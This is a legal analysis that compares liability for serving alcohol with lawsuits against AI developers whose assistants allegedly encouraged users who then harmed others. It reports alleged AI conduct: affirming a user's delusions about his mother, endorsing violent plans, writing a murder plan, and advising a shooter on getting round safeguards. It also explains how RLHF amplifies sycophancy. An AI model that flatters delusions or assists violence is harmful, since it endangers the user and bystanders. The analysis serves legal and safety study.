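# Developer liability when an AI assistant encourages a user who then harms others: applying the law on serving alcohol

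## How alcohol law makes a server pay for what a drinker does

Dram shop liability makes a business that sells alcohol liable for harm a customer does after the business should have refused to serve him. The name comes from shops that sold spirits by the dram, a small measure. Social host liability is the same kind of liability for someone who serves alcohol privately, without selling it. The person suing is usually a stranger to the server, such as a pedestrian the customer ran over on the way home. A suit by someone the drinker hurt, rather than by the drinker, is called a third-party claim.

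Developers of AI assistants now face similar suits. An assistant is a conversational program built on a language model, and its developer is the company that trains the model and usually also runs the assistant. Victims allege that an assistant told a user his plan was right or justified, that the user then hurt someone, and that the developer should pay. These cases involve no alcohol, so no dram shop statute applies. The comparison is still useful because courts and legislatures have argued since the 1850s about when someone who supplies something that impairs another person's judgment should pay for the harm that person then causes.

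### The elements of negligence

If no special statute applies, the victim sues the server for negligence, which is carelessness for which the law makes a person pay. To win, she must prove that each of five things is more likely than not.

An injured person who sues a server must first show that the server owed her a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to protect a given class of people from a given kind of harm. Judges decide whether a duty exists, partly as a matter of policy. In New Jersey, whose courts have developed much of the law in this field, they weigh the relationship between the parties, the nature of the risk, the defendant's opportunity and ability to take care, and the public interest. The New Jersey Supreme Court restated these four considerations in *Estate of Brandon Tyler Narleski v. Nicholas Gomes* (2020). A server breaches the duty by failing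 to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. A bartender who serves a ninth whisky to a man who is falling off his stool has probably breached it, but one who serves a steady, quiet customer probably has not, even if a blood test later shows that the customer was drunk.

Causation has two parts. Cause in fact requires that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If the man arrived so drunk that the bar's single beer made no difference to his driving, the claim fails. Proximate cause limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. Serving a drunk man is careless because he may drive into someone. If he gives the next customer influenza, the bar is not liable, even though he would have gone home earlier without the drink. The last element is damage, which means an actual loss such as an injury or a wrecked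 car.

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that general kind of harm. Judges consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause, rather than as a separate element, so two courts can reject the same claim for reasons that look quite different.

### From the drinker's fault to the seller's

Until the middle of the twentieth century, plaintiffs who sued taverns for negligence usually lost because courts held that drinking the alcohol, not selling it, was the proximate cause of the harm. In effect, judges treated the customer's decision to drink as a superseding cause, a later act that ends the earlier actor's liability. The California Supreme Court recounted in *Ennabe v. Manosa* (2014) that California courts followed this rule for most of the century. They reaffirmed it in *Cole v. Rush* (1955).

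The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Rappaport v. Nichols* (1959) reviews earlier decisions on whether a server is liable when a drunk customer harms someone else. In a 1949 California case, a tavern allegedly sold alcohol to a minor who was already drunk and who then drove into the plaintiffs' car. The majority held that only the drinking, not the sale, was a proximate cause. Justice Dooling dissented because courts already held car owners liable for lending a car to a drunk, and he thought the tavern's case was no different. Maryland's judges rejected a similar claim in 1951, stressing that their legislature had never passed a dram shop act, although many others had. In 1958 Iowa's judges found the sale "too remote" from the crash. They accepted that a server might foresee a drunk customer hurting himself, but thought it "not at all clear" that he would assault someone or drive into somebody.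 The New Jersey court found this distinction unconvincing, and it seems hard to defend, since a drunk driver endangers other people as well as himself.

Legislatures had broken with the rule a century earlier. In 1853 Indiana passed a civil damage act, as early dram shop statutes were known, but repealed it five years later. Pennsylvania's act of 1854 made anyone who wrongfully furnished alcohol to a minor liable for injuries "in consequence of such furnishing". The temperance movement wanted such laws partly to protect drinkers' families, and the acts still in force in New York and Illinois allow claims for loss of "means of support". Many of the acts imposed strict liability, so sellers had to pay even without proof that they had been careless.

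Courts applying these statutes readily found the causal link. In *Manning v. Yokas*, a 1957 Pennsylvania case, a seller had supplied alcohol to a minor who then drove into the plaintiffs. The state's supreme court compared the car to a knife, reasoning that if an innkeeper plied a minor with whisky until he turned aggressive and stabbed someone, nobody would doubt that the innkeeper was liable under the act. The court thus counted deliberate violence among the consequences of serving alcohol. A year later, after the 1854 act had been repealed, another Pennsylvania court applied ordinary negligence principles and upheld a verdict for a drunken patron whom another patron had assaulted as he was leaving the taproom.

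*Rappaport* established that a server could be liable under the common law, the law that judges make case by case, to strangers whom a drinker injures on the road. Robert Nichols had just turned eighteen. According to the complaint, four taverns in Newark served him on a November night in 1957. He left the last at about two in the morning and within twenty minutes collided with a car driven by Arthur Rappaport, who died. The administrator of Rappaport's estate sued the taverns, but the trial judge dismissed her claim because applying foreseeability to such facts would "stretch the intent of the doctrine too far". She could not rely on a civil damage act because New Jersey had repealed its Prohibition-era one in 1934.

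All seven justices sided with her. They reasoned that a person can be negligent by creating a situation that other people's predictable actions make dangerous. Courts elsewhere had already allowed claims against a defendant who lent a minor a rifle and sold him cartridges, and against a cab company that left a taxi unattended with the key in the ignition. A tavern keeper who serves a visibly drunk customer, or one he knows or should know is a minor, creates a similar danger because people commonly drive to and from taverns. State law forbade both kinds of sale, and the justices read the ban as protecting the travelling public as well as the drinker. Breaking it therefore counted as evidence of negligence, though a tavern could still argue that it had no reason to know the customer was drunk or a minor and had acted prudently.

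On causation, the New Jersey Supreme Court asked whether the sale had been a "substantial factor" in bringing about the death. Nichols's bad driving did not by itself relieve the taverns of liability, because an earlier wrongdoer remains liable if the intervening act is foreseeable or a normal incident of the risk he created. A jury would ordinarily decide whether it was. The taverns objected that the burden would be "inconceivable". The justices replied that a tavern could always meet its responsibility by taking due care, and that a liquor licence is a privilege. Their ruling did not cover lawful sales or people outside the liquor business.

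California followed in 1971 with *Vesely v. Sager*. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, William Sager's Buckhorn Lodge went on serving a customer long after closing time, until he was visibly drunk. The only road out was steep, winding and narrow, and the customer drove the wrong way along it and hit Miles Vesely's car. The California Supreme Court overruled *Cole* and held that serving a person who is already drunk can be a proximate cause of the harm he does to others, at least where the server has broken the criminal statute against it. The court called the old causal rule "patently unsound", and repeated the phrase in *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976) when it applied the new liability to a Nevada business whose customer had driven back into California. In *Coulter v. Superior Court* (1978), it extended the liability to private hosts.

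The legislature undid all three decisions within the year. Civil Code section 1714, as published by Public.Law, still names them and declares that drinking alcohol, not furnishing it, is the proximate cause of injuries that an intoxicated person inflicts. The way drunk driving causes harm had not changed between 1971 and 1978, so the provision is better read as a decision about who should pay, even though it is worded in terms of causation. Courts that relied on it as a finding about how harm happens would be misreading it.

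### Five states today

The statutes of five large states now differ widely on server liability. The table covers claims by injured third parties and leaves out some minor rules.

| State | Who can be liable | For serving whom | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Licensed sellers and servers, and anyone else who sells alcohol | An obviously intoxicated customer | It was apparent to the provider that the customer was a clear danger to himself and others, and his intoxication proximately caused the harm |
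| Texas, minors | An adult of 21 or over who is not the minor's parent, guardian, spouse or court-appointed custodian | Someone under 18 | The adult knowingly served the minor, or knowingly allowed it on his own premises |
| New York | Anyone who unlawfully sells liquor or unlawfully helps to procure it | An intoxicated person | The unlawful act caused or contributed to the intoxication |
| New York, minors | Anyone who unlawfully furnishes alcohol or helps to procure it | Someone under 21 | The provider knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that the drinker was under 21 |
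| Illinois | Licensed sellers | Anyone | The seller's alcohol caused the intoxication |
| Florida | Anyone who sells or furnishes alcohol | Someone under the drinking age, or a habitual addict | A wilful and unlawful supply to the minor, or knowing service to the addict |
| California | Licensed sellers, those who need a licence, and anyone else who makes a sale | An obviously intoxicated person under 21 | The sale or gift proximately caused the injury |
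| California, at home | An adult who supplies alcohol at his residence | Someone under 21 | The adult knew, or should have known, the drinker's age |

Chapter 2 of the Texas Legislature's *Alcoholic Beverage Code* deliberately sets a high threshold for liability. In 1987 the state's judges announced that a licensee would be liable for serving a customer it knew or should have known was intoxicated. The legislature adopted its own statute the same week, and the Texas Supreme Court has since acknowledged that the statute requires more than the judges' rule did. The customer's drunkenness must have been apparent to the provider and must have reached the point of clear danger. The chapter replaces the common law for sellers, so they owe no other duties in the matter. A separate provision gives employers who train their servers a safe harbour, a rule that protects a defendant who took specified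 precautions.

In New York, the claim depends on a breach of the liquor laws. Under *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 11-101* (Public.Law), a person injured by an intoxicated person can sue whoever unlawfully sold that person the liquor, and can recover actual losses plus exemplary damages, which punish the seller. In practice, the plaintiff must show that the customer was visibly intoxicated when he bought the liquor, according to Nolo's guide to the state's law. *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 11-100* (Public.Law) covers drinkers under 21 and allows only actual damages. A plaintiff who fits neither section cannot sue for carelessly providing alcohol, because New York's common law recognises no such claim. Courts also read the sections closely. In one case, a convenience store clerk sold alcohol to a seventeen-year-old with a fake identity card, who shared it with friends, one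 of whom became drunk. The store was liable only for injuries that the buyer himself caused, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Liability for Providing Alcohol to Under-Age Purchaser Only Triggered by Injury Caused* (2013).

A seller is much easier to hold liable in Illinois than in Texas, but Illinois caps what the seller pays, while the Texas chapter has no such cap. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *235 ILCS 5/6-21*, a licensed seller is liable if its alcohol caused the intoxication. The victim need not show that the customer looked drunk, according to Nolo's *Illinois Dram Shop Laws and Social Host Liability for Alcohol-Related Accidents*. The drinker can claim nothing, and everyone else has one year to sue. Jurors set the damages without hearing about the caps, but the judgment cannot exceed them. For 2026, the Illinois Comptroller's *Dram Shop Liability Limits* (2026)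 puts the caps at $90,411.55 for each person's injury or property damage and $110,503.00 for a family's loss of support or companionship. A pedestrian with injuries worth $500,000 can therefore recover less than a fifth of that from the bar. She cannot recover more if the driver drank at several bars, because the limits cover all the liable bars as a group, according to the Illinois Courts' jury instructions.

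Florida and California protect sellers most, and they are also where plaintiffs have filed most of the suits against developers over users who hurt other people. A Florida bar that serves a plainly drunk adult, watches him pick up his car keys and serves him again is not liable for the crash unless it knows he is an addict. The exception for addicts in the Florida Senate's *Liability for injury or damage resulting from intoxication* (2025) depends on what the server has learned about the person over time, not on how he looks that evening. A product that stores weeks of conversation with a user is closer to a server who knows a customer's history than to one who has just met him. California's protection is nearly as broad. A seller who serves an obviously drunk 30-year-old commits a crime but is not liable to anyone the drinker then hurts.

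A developer in either state can therefore argue that even a bar would not have to pay. That argument has some force as policy, but it is legally weaker than it looks because both immunities cover only alcohol. As the California Supreme Court explains in *Ennabe*, the legislature had to create California's immunity in 1978 because ordinary negligence principles, as the courts were then developing them, would have made servers liable. Without the immunity, the general rule in the same section of the Civil Code applies, and everyone is responsible for their own negligent acts.

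### Sellers and hosts

*Rappaport* did not cover private hosts, and most states still treat them far more leniently than bars. New Jersey is the major exception, because of *Kelly v. Gwinnell*. *Social Host Liability*, a 1986 article, recounts that Donald Gwinnell had been drinking at the home of Joseph and Catherine Zak on the evening of 11 January 1980 and collided head-on with Marie Kelly while driving home in Middletown Township. Kelly's chemist put his blood alcohol at 0.286 per cent, nearly three times the legal limit at the time, and estimated that he might have had as many as thirteen drinks. Gwinnell left at about 8:45, and the chemist certified that his drunkenness would have been unmistakable by 8:30. These details come from the opinion of the lower court, where Kelly's claim against the Zaks had failed on summary judgment, meaning without a trial.

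The plaintiff won on appeal in *Kelly v. Gwinnell* (1984). A majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a host who serves an adult guest, knowing that he is drunk and will be driving, is liable to the people the guest injures. It wanted to compensate victims and discourage hosts from serving drunk guests another drink. The majority answered the complaint that liability would spoil social life by saying that it saw no great threat to society in a revision of "cocktail-party customs". In an earlier case about an underage guest, a New Jersey court had reasoned that it makes little sense to hold a tavern keeper liable but spare a host who did the same thing.

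The case for leniency has never quite answered that argument directly, because it concerns hosts as defendants. The New Jersey Commission on Alcoholic Beverage Liability (1985), which the legislature set up after *Kelly*, stated that case fairly. A host whose behavior was socially accepted could face a verdict he couldn't afford. Because the court had limited its ruling to the facts of the case, he also couldn't tell what was expected of him at a large party or where guests poured their own drinks. Allstate, an insurer, told the commission that eight of its nine pending host cases were attempts to extend the ruling. The commission recommended liability in limited circumstances that the legislature would specify, rather than immunity, and concluded that the effect on homeowners' insurance would be minimal.

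The legislature largely followed *Kelly* but narrowed it. The victim of an adult guest must show that the host "willfully and knowingly" provided alcohol to someone visibly intoxicated, either in the host's presence or in circumstances showing reckless disregard for others. The victim must also show that the host failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, and that the injury came from negligent driving. The state's separate act for sellers does not require wilfulness. It is enough that a licensee serves a visibly intoxicated customer, or a minor it should have recognised as one.

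A host can be liable for a drunk guest's crash even if he did not supply the alcohol. In *Narleski*, a nineteen-year-old let friends drink in his bedroom while his parents were out. The friends had brought their own vodka, and one of them later crashed, killing another. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a host under 21 can be liable if he knowingly makes his home available for underage drinking, lets a visibly drunk guest keep drinking, should know that the guest will drive, and takes no reasonable step to stop him. It is no defence that the guests paid for the alcohol.

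However, whether guests pay can matter a good deal. At the California party in *Ennabe*, a friend of the young hostess stood at the gate and charged uninvited guests three to five dollars for access to the rum punch, tequila and beer inside. One of them, drunk and under 21, drove over another guest and killed him. The hostess would have kept a host's immunity if the drinks had been free. The court held that a jury could find she had sold alcohol by charging the entrance fee, and sent the case back.

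The Supreme Court of Canada refused to follow New Jersey. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), a guest drove away drunk from a private party to which people had brought their own alcohol, and the collision left Zoe Childs paralysed. The judges held that the hosts of such parties do not, as a general rule, owe a duty of care to other people on the road. The trial judge had not found that the hosts knew how drunk their guest was, so on the evidence the harm was not foreseeable to them. Even if it had been, their fault was at most nonfeasance, a failure to stop a risk that someone else created. The law is much readier to impose a duty for misfeasance, which means creating or increasing a risk by one's own acts. Canadian law does place a duty to other road users on commercial servers. The judges distinguished them from private hosts because a business is better able to monitor what its customers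 drink, works under regulations that the public relies on, and profits from serving more. They left open the possibility that a host who keeps serving a visibly drunk guest, knowing that the guest will drive, might increase the risk enough to owe a duty.

On most of these grounds, a developer resembles a seller more than a social host. It is a business, it can buy insurance, and it can use software to monitor every conversation, which is closer supervision than a bartender can give a room. The fact that many users pay nothing does little to weaken the comparison, because Illinois and California law also make licensed sellers liable for drinks they give away. One argument for protecting hosts does apply to developers. A statute forbids tavern keepers to serve drunk customers, but developers have few rules as precise about when an assistant must stop agreeing with someone, and the New Jersey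 commission thought it unfair to make people guess.

### The neighbour hypothetical

An invented case helps show which parts of alcohol law carry over. Over three weeks, a man tells an assistant that his neighbour is spying on him. He mentions that he has not slept for four days. The assistant agrees with him about the neighbour, and when he describes a plan to force the neighbour's car off the road, it calls the plan understandable and brave. Those replies are endorsements, meaning statements that a user's belief or plan is right, justified or worth carrying out. The developer's software twice flags the chat as possibly dangerous, but nobody reads it. The next morning the man forces the neighbour's car off the road, injuring the neighbour and a passing cyclist. Their damages come to $1,000,000.

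If a bar had kept the man drinking that night instead, with the same result in the morning, the victims' chances of recovering damages from the bar would depend mostly on the state. In Florida and California they would have no claim if he was 21 or over, unless Florida's rule on known addicts applied. In Texas they would have to prove that the danger he posed was apparent to whoever served him, and in New York that the sale was unlawful. Only in Illinois could they recover without evidence of how he looked or behaved at the bar, provided that the bar's alcohol had made him drunk and that he was still drunk when he drove. The text of the Illinois statute does not limit it to accidents. Together, the two victims could collect at most $180,823.10 there for their bodily injuries.

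## The lawsuits over assistants whose users hurt other people

By early December 2026, plaintiffs had filed more than forty suits in United States courts against developers of AI assistants whose users hurt other people or set out to. The suits arise from only six incidents, and 38 of the suits concern one school shooting in Canada. Nearly all are against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Each suit partly resembles the case of the neighbour, but none matches it exactly.

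Many more suits concern harm to the users themselves, which in alcohol law would be the drinker's own claim. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports more than 30 suits of both kinds against AI companies before September. Another 30 were filed on 2 September, and two days later *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) put the total against OpenAI alone at more than 50. Nine states have also sued the company. The eight that sued on 14 October mainly accuse it of passing off a harmful product as safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

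No court has yet tested the plaintiffs' allegations at trial. OpenAI has admitted some of the facts about the Canadian shooting, but most of what follows is the plaintiffs' account.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

According to the police, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, beat and strangled his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in August 2025 and then killed himself. They shared a house in Greenwich, Connecticut. That December, First County Bank, acting for Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court (*First County Bank v. OpenAI*). *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reported that it was the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide rather than a suicide.

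The estate alleges that ChatGPT spent months confirming Soelberg's suspicions. It allegedly agreed that a printer in the house was a surveillance device, that his mother was monitoring him, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through the vents of his car. It told him he had divine powers and that his enemies feared him. According to the estate, it never suggested he see a mental health professional.

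Soelberg posted hours of video of his conversations on YouTube, which support some of the estate's claims. In the videos, the chatbot tells him that he is not mentally ill and that people are conspiring against him. None of the public conversations discuss killing his mother or himself, but the estate says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. The evidence now public shows that ChatGPT agreed with a delusion about Adams, but not that it endorsed a plan to hurt her.

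The estate blames the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It alleges that OpenAI instructed the model not to challenge false premises, and squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release it a day before a Google product. It also complains of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise users regardless of merit. The other defendants include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Microsoft, its business partner. The estate wants damages and a court order requiring safeguards. OpenAI's first statement did not address the legal claims, but called the deaths heartbreaking and said the company was training ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards help.

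Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court on 29 December 2025, claiming in *Lyons v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the case or pause it until the state court had dealt with the Adams suit. Federal judges can defer to a closely similar state case only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

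One of his reasons bears on third-party claims. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the defendant knew about, and a developer might know that its assistant endangers users without knowing that it endangers the people around them. Iowa's judges made a similar distinction in 1958 between a drunk customer hurting himself and hurting someone else. Seeborg did not say which category Adams's death falls into. His ruling was five pages long, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, and it decided only whether the federal case should wait.

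### The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco

The Adams suit is now one of a large group. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve suits from four California counties into Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431). Coordination puts similar cases before one trial judge, who can manage the evidence and decide common legal questions once. The plaintiffs who asked for it argued that separate judges might reach inconsistent rulings because appeal courts had decided so little about chatbots.

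OpenAI supported the request. The Adams estate opposed it, as did the father of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide. The Adams case fits the group poorly, because the lawyers who proposed the group described it as suits for consumers injured or killed through using ChatGPT, and Adams never used ChatGPT. Murphy nevertheless included her estate's claim, and stayed all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. During the stay, nobody could challenge the legal basis of the complaints, which helps explain why the oldest third-party suit has produced no decision on duty.

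By December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* recounts that families brought many of them over self-harm or suicide. The main legal dispute so far is whether ChatGPT is a product. If it is, the plaintiffs can rely on strict liability for defects without proving carelessness. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a software-based service, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The families answer that OpenAI's deliberate design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects like any other.

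The outcome will affect how much the comparison with alcohol matters. If OpenAI wins on this point, the plaintiffs will have to rely on negligence, and the estate of someone who never used the app will have to show that the company owed her a duty of care.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her eleven-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a staff member before killing herself.

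The two sides agree on much of what OpenAI did before the shooting. In June 2025, eight months earlier, its software flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. According to one of the complaints, the label was "gun violence activity and planning". Staff reviewed the conversations, and the company closed the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

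The parties dispute how OpenAI decided not to alert the police. Soon after the shooting, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that staff had debated calling the police and that the company's leaders had decided against it. The plaintiffs allege that the investigators who read the conversations found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. They make part of that allegation "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs had taken part, and denied that political or public relations factors were involved. He did refer to "our original referral decision", so the company accepts that someone considered a report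 and decided not to make one.

The victims have filed 37 suits in federal court in San Francisco. Families of seven people killed or injured sued in April, and thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. They accuse OpenAI and Altman of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting through ChatGPT's conversations with the shooter. According to Dupré, the September plaintiffs say that ChatGPT gave the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement".

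British Columbia filed its own suit in the same court on Monday 21 September, the date that fits both Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* and Weichel's (2026) *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The province focuses on OpenAI not having alerted the police. Its lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". They also allege that ChatGPT had a history of validating users in crisis and that OpenAI did not enforce the protections it advertised. Officials have promised any proceeds to the town, including for a new school.

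OpenAI first responded that the cases are in the wrong country. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes motions in which the company argued that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia, and that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The province's attorney general replied that the decision not to call the police was made in California. Both points are fair, and which one prevails could matter a good deal to the victims. In British Columbia, their cases would go before courts bound by *Childs v. Desormeaux*, the Canadian decision that spared private hosts from liability but left in place the duty that commercial servers owe to other road users.

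On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI and Altman's attempt to keep the conversations secret. They had relied on the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages. Corley found that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy, that the province opposed it, and that OpenAI had not shown that the statute covers ChatGPT. She wrote that a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The plaintiffs' allegations therefore concern ChatGPT's responses as well as OpenAI's silence.

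She ordered the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints and most of their supporting papers publicly on 8 December, leaving out any operational guidance on weapons and the names of certain third parties. The complete logs stay sealed while the two sides negotiate over them. Until the papers appear, the fullest public account comes from two articles in the magazine *Mother Jones*, partly based on unnamed sources. The magazine reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device the shooter made and had advised her on getting round its safeguards.

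On 7 December OpenAI moved to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, the company counted over 1,800 times that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests and over 500 times that it pointed her towards professional help. The company accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It also said that after updates in autumn 2025 the shooter complained about the new versions, said she would use another company's model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent.

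These figures give OpenAI only limited help. Without the total number of prompts, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT refused most of the dangerous ones or only a small share, and a single answer that encouraged violence could matter more than hundreds of refusals. The refusals are also evidence of what OpenAI's systems had detected. A bartender who had turned a customer away 1,800 times would struggle to claim that he had noticed nothing wrong. The fall in her use is better evidence for the company, since it suggests that the later safeguards worked and that she may have looked for help elsewhere.

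### Florida, Miami, North Carolina and a stalking case

In *Joshi v. OpenAI*, the widow of one of the two men killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing in federal court in Florida. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. In late September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the user intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI can more plausibly claim ignorance here than it can about Tumbler Ridge, where its staff had read the conversations and closed the account. Florida's attorney general is also criminally investigating OpenAI over the Florida State shooting.

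A woman sued OpenAI as Jane Doe in San Francisco in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT fed her former partner's delusions and wrote clinical-looking reports about her, which he used to harass her. According to her complaint, OpenAI's software suspended his account over suspected mass-casualty weapons activity, but an employee restored it the next day. She says that she later reported him to the company and that it failed to act. Her lawyers said that OpenAI agreed to suspend the account once she went to court, but refused her other requests. If she can prove all this, OpenAI would be much like a bar that throws a customer out and then invites him back in.

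*Gavalas v. Google* is the only case here against another developer. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's assistant, Gemini, drew his son into a delusion and sent him, armed, to a place near Miami's airport to intercept a truck. No truck came and he attacked no one, but he died by suicide a few days later. Google answered that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. Because no stranger was harmed, this is a user's claim, like *Lyons*. If the truck had arrived, its driver might have had a third-party claim on almost the same evidence.

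In the most recent suit, James Gates of North Carolina alleges that his estranged wife tried to poison him in 2025 after ChatGPT helped her plan his murder. He claims that ChatGPT first strengthened her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. He has brought nine causes of action against OpenAI and Altman. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, according to the Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*.

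Bernard and Hendrix listed the Gates case on 18 October as a suit filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 14 October. It must therefore be older than news outlets suggested when they treated it as a November filing. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) dated it to the Thursday before its report of 9 November. Gates's lawyers expect the suit to join the Adams case in JCCP 5431.

### Five alleged acts

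The plaintiffs accuse developers of five acts, and a court could find a developer liable for one but not the others. The table pairs each act with the closest thing a bar might do.

| Alleged act | Cases in which it is prominent | Nearest counterpart in a bar |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false belief | Adams, Doe, Gavalas, Gates | Serving the drinks that cloud a customer's judgment |
| Endorsing a plan | Tumbler Ridge, Gavalas, Gates | Telling a drunk customer that he is fine to drive |
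| Supplying information | Tumbler Ridge, Joshi, Gates | Lending him a car |
| Continuing service after a flag | Doe, Tumbler Ridge | Pouring another round after noticing that he is drunk |
| Not telling anyone | Tumbler Ridge, Joshi | Watching him drive away without calling the police |

Continuing to serve a user after a flag comes closest to what dram shop law punishes, because the server acts after seeing the warning signs. Doe's allegation is the clearest example, since she says a person reviewed the flag and restored the account. Tumbler Ridge is weaker on this point because OpenAI closed the shooter's first account, so the plaintiffs have to argue that it should have recognised her when she came back. A bar would face the same argument if it threw a customer out and then served him the next week without recognising him.

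Alcohol law is hardest to apply to OpenAI's failure to tell anyone about the shooter. A bar is liable because it served the drink, and whether it called the police afterwards ordinarily does not matter. Silence alone is only nonfeasance (a failure to act), yet British Columbia has made it central to its case. The victims also allege that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter, which would be misfeasance (wrongful action). This gives them a second argument if the one about the police fails.

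Agreement with a false belief resembles alcohol because it allegedly impairs the user's judgment. It is also the most common of the five and usually harmless, so the Adams estate has to show why agreeing with this user about his mother was different. When an assistant supplies information such as a murder plan, the danger is clear from the contents, whatever the state of the person asking, so the case against the developer hardly needs alcohol law.

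### No ruling on duty so far

As of 7 December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the developer of an AI assistant owes a duty of care to strangers whom its users hurt. The closest ruling is probably *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's suicide go forward in 2025, but her son was the user.

Motions pending in the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State cases raise the question of what duty a developer owes to strangers. Judge Corley may never decide it, because she could accept OpenAI's argument that the Tumbler Ridge suits belong in British Columbia and dismiss them on that ground. The first American ruling on the question might then come from the Florida court, in a case where OpenAI says it had no warning.

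## Why an assistant endorses a harmful plan, and how often

Most of the plaintiffs allege that an assistant agreed with a user when it should have challenged him. This tendency to agree, called sycophancy, comes at least partly from how developers train assistants. Researchers have measured how often it leads assistants to approve of harmful conduct, but they know much less about what users do afterwards.

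### How training rewards agreement

A developer first trains a model to predict text, then trains it to imitate good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Part of the score is based on human preferences. People choose which of two answers they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices so that it can score answers nobody has read.

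Suppose the man in the neighbour hypothetical says he is being spied on, and one draft reply sympathises while the other asks how he knows. The rater knows only what the man wrote and cannot check it, so the sympathetic reply may well seem kinder and more helpful.

Training can turn a slight preference of this kind into a habit. Suppose raters pick the agreeing reply in 55 comparisons out of 100. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, that reply scores higher than the alternative by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. In theory, training multiplies the odds of the reply by e^(0.2/β), where β sets how closely the developer holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, and a model that used to agree half the time now agrees about 88 per cent of the time. Real training mixes in other rewards, such as one for accuracy, so the effect is rarely that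 large. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy under RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) increases when agreeing answers are over-represented among the model's highest-scoring ones.

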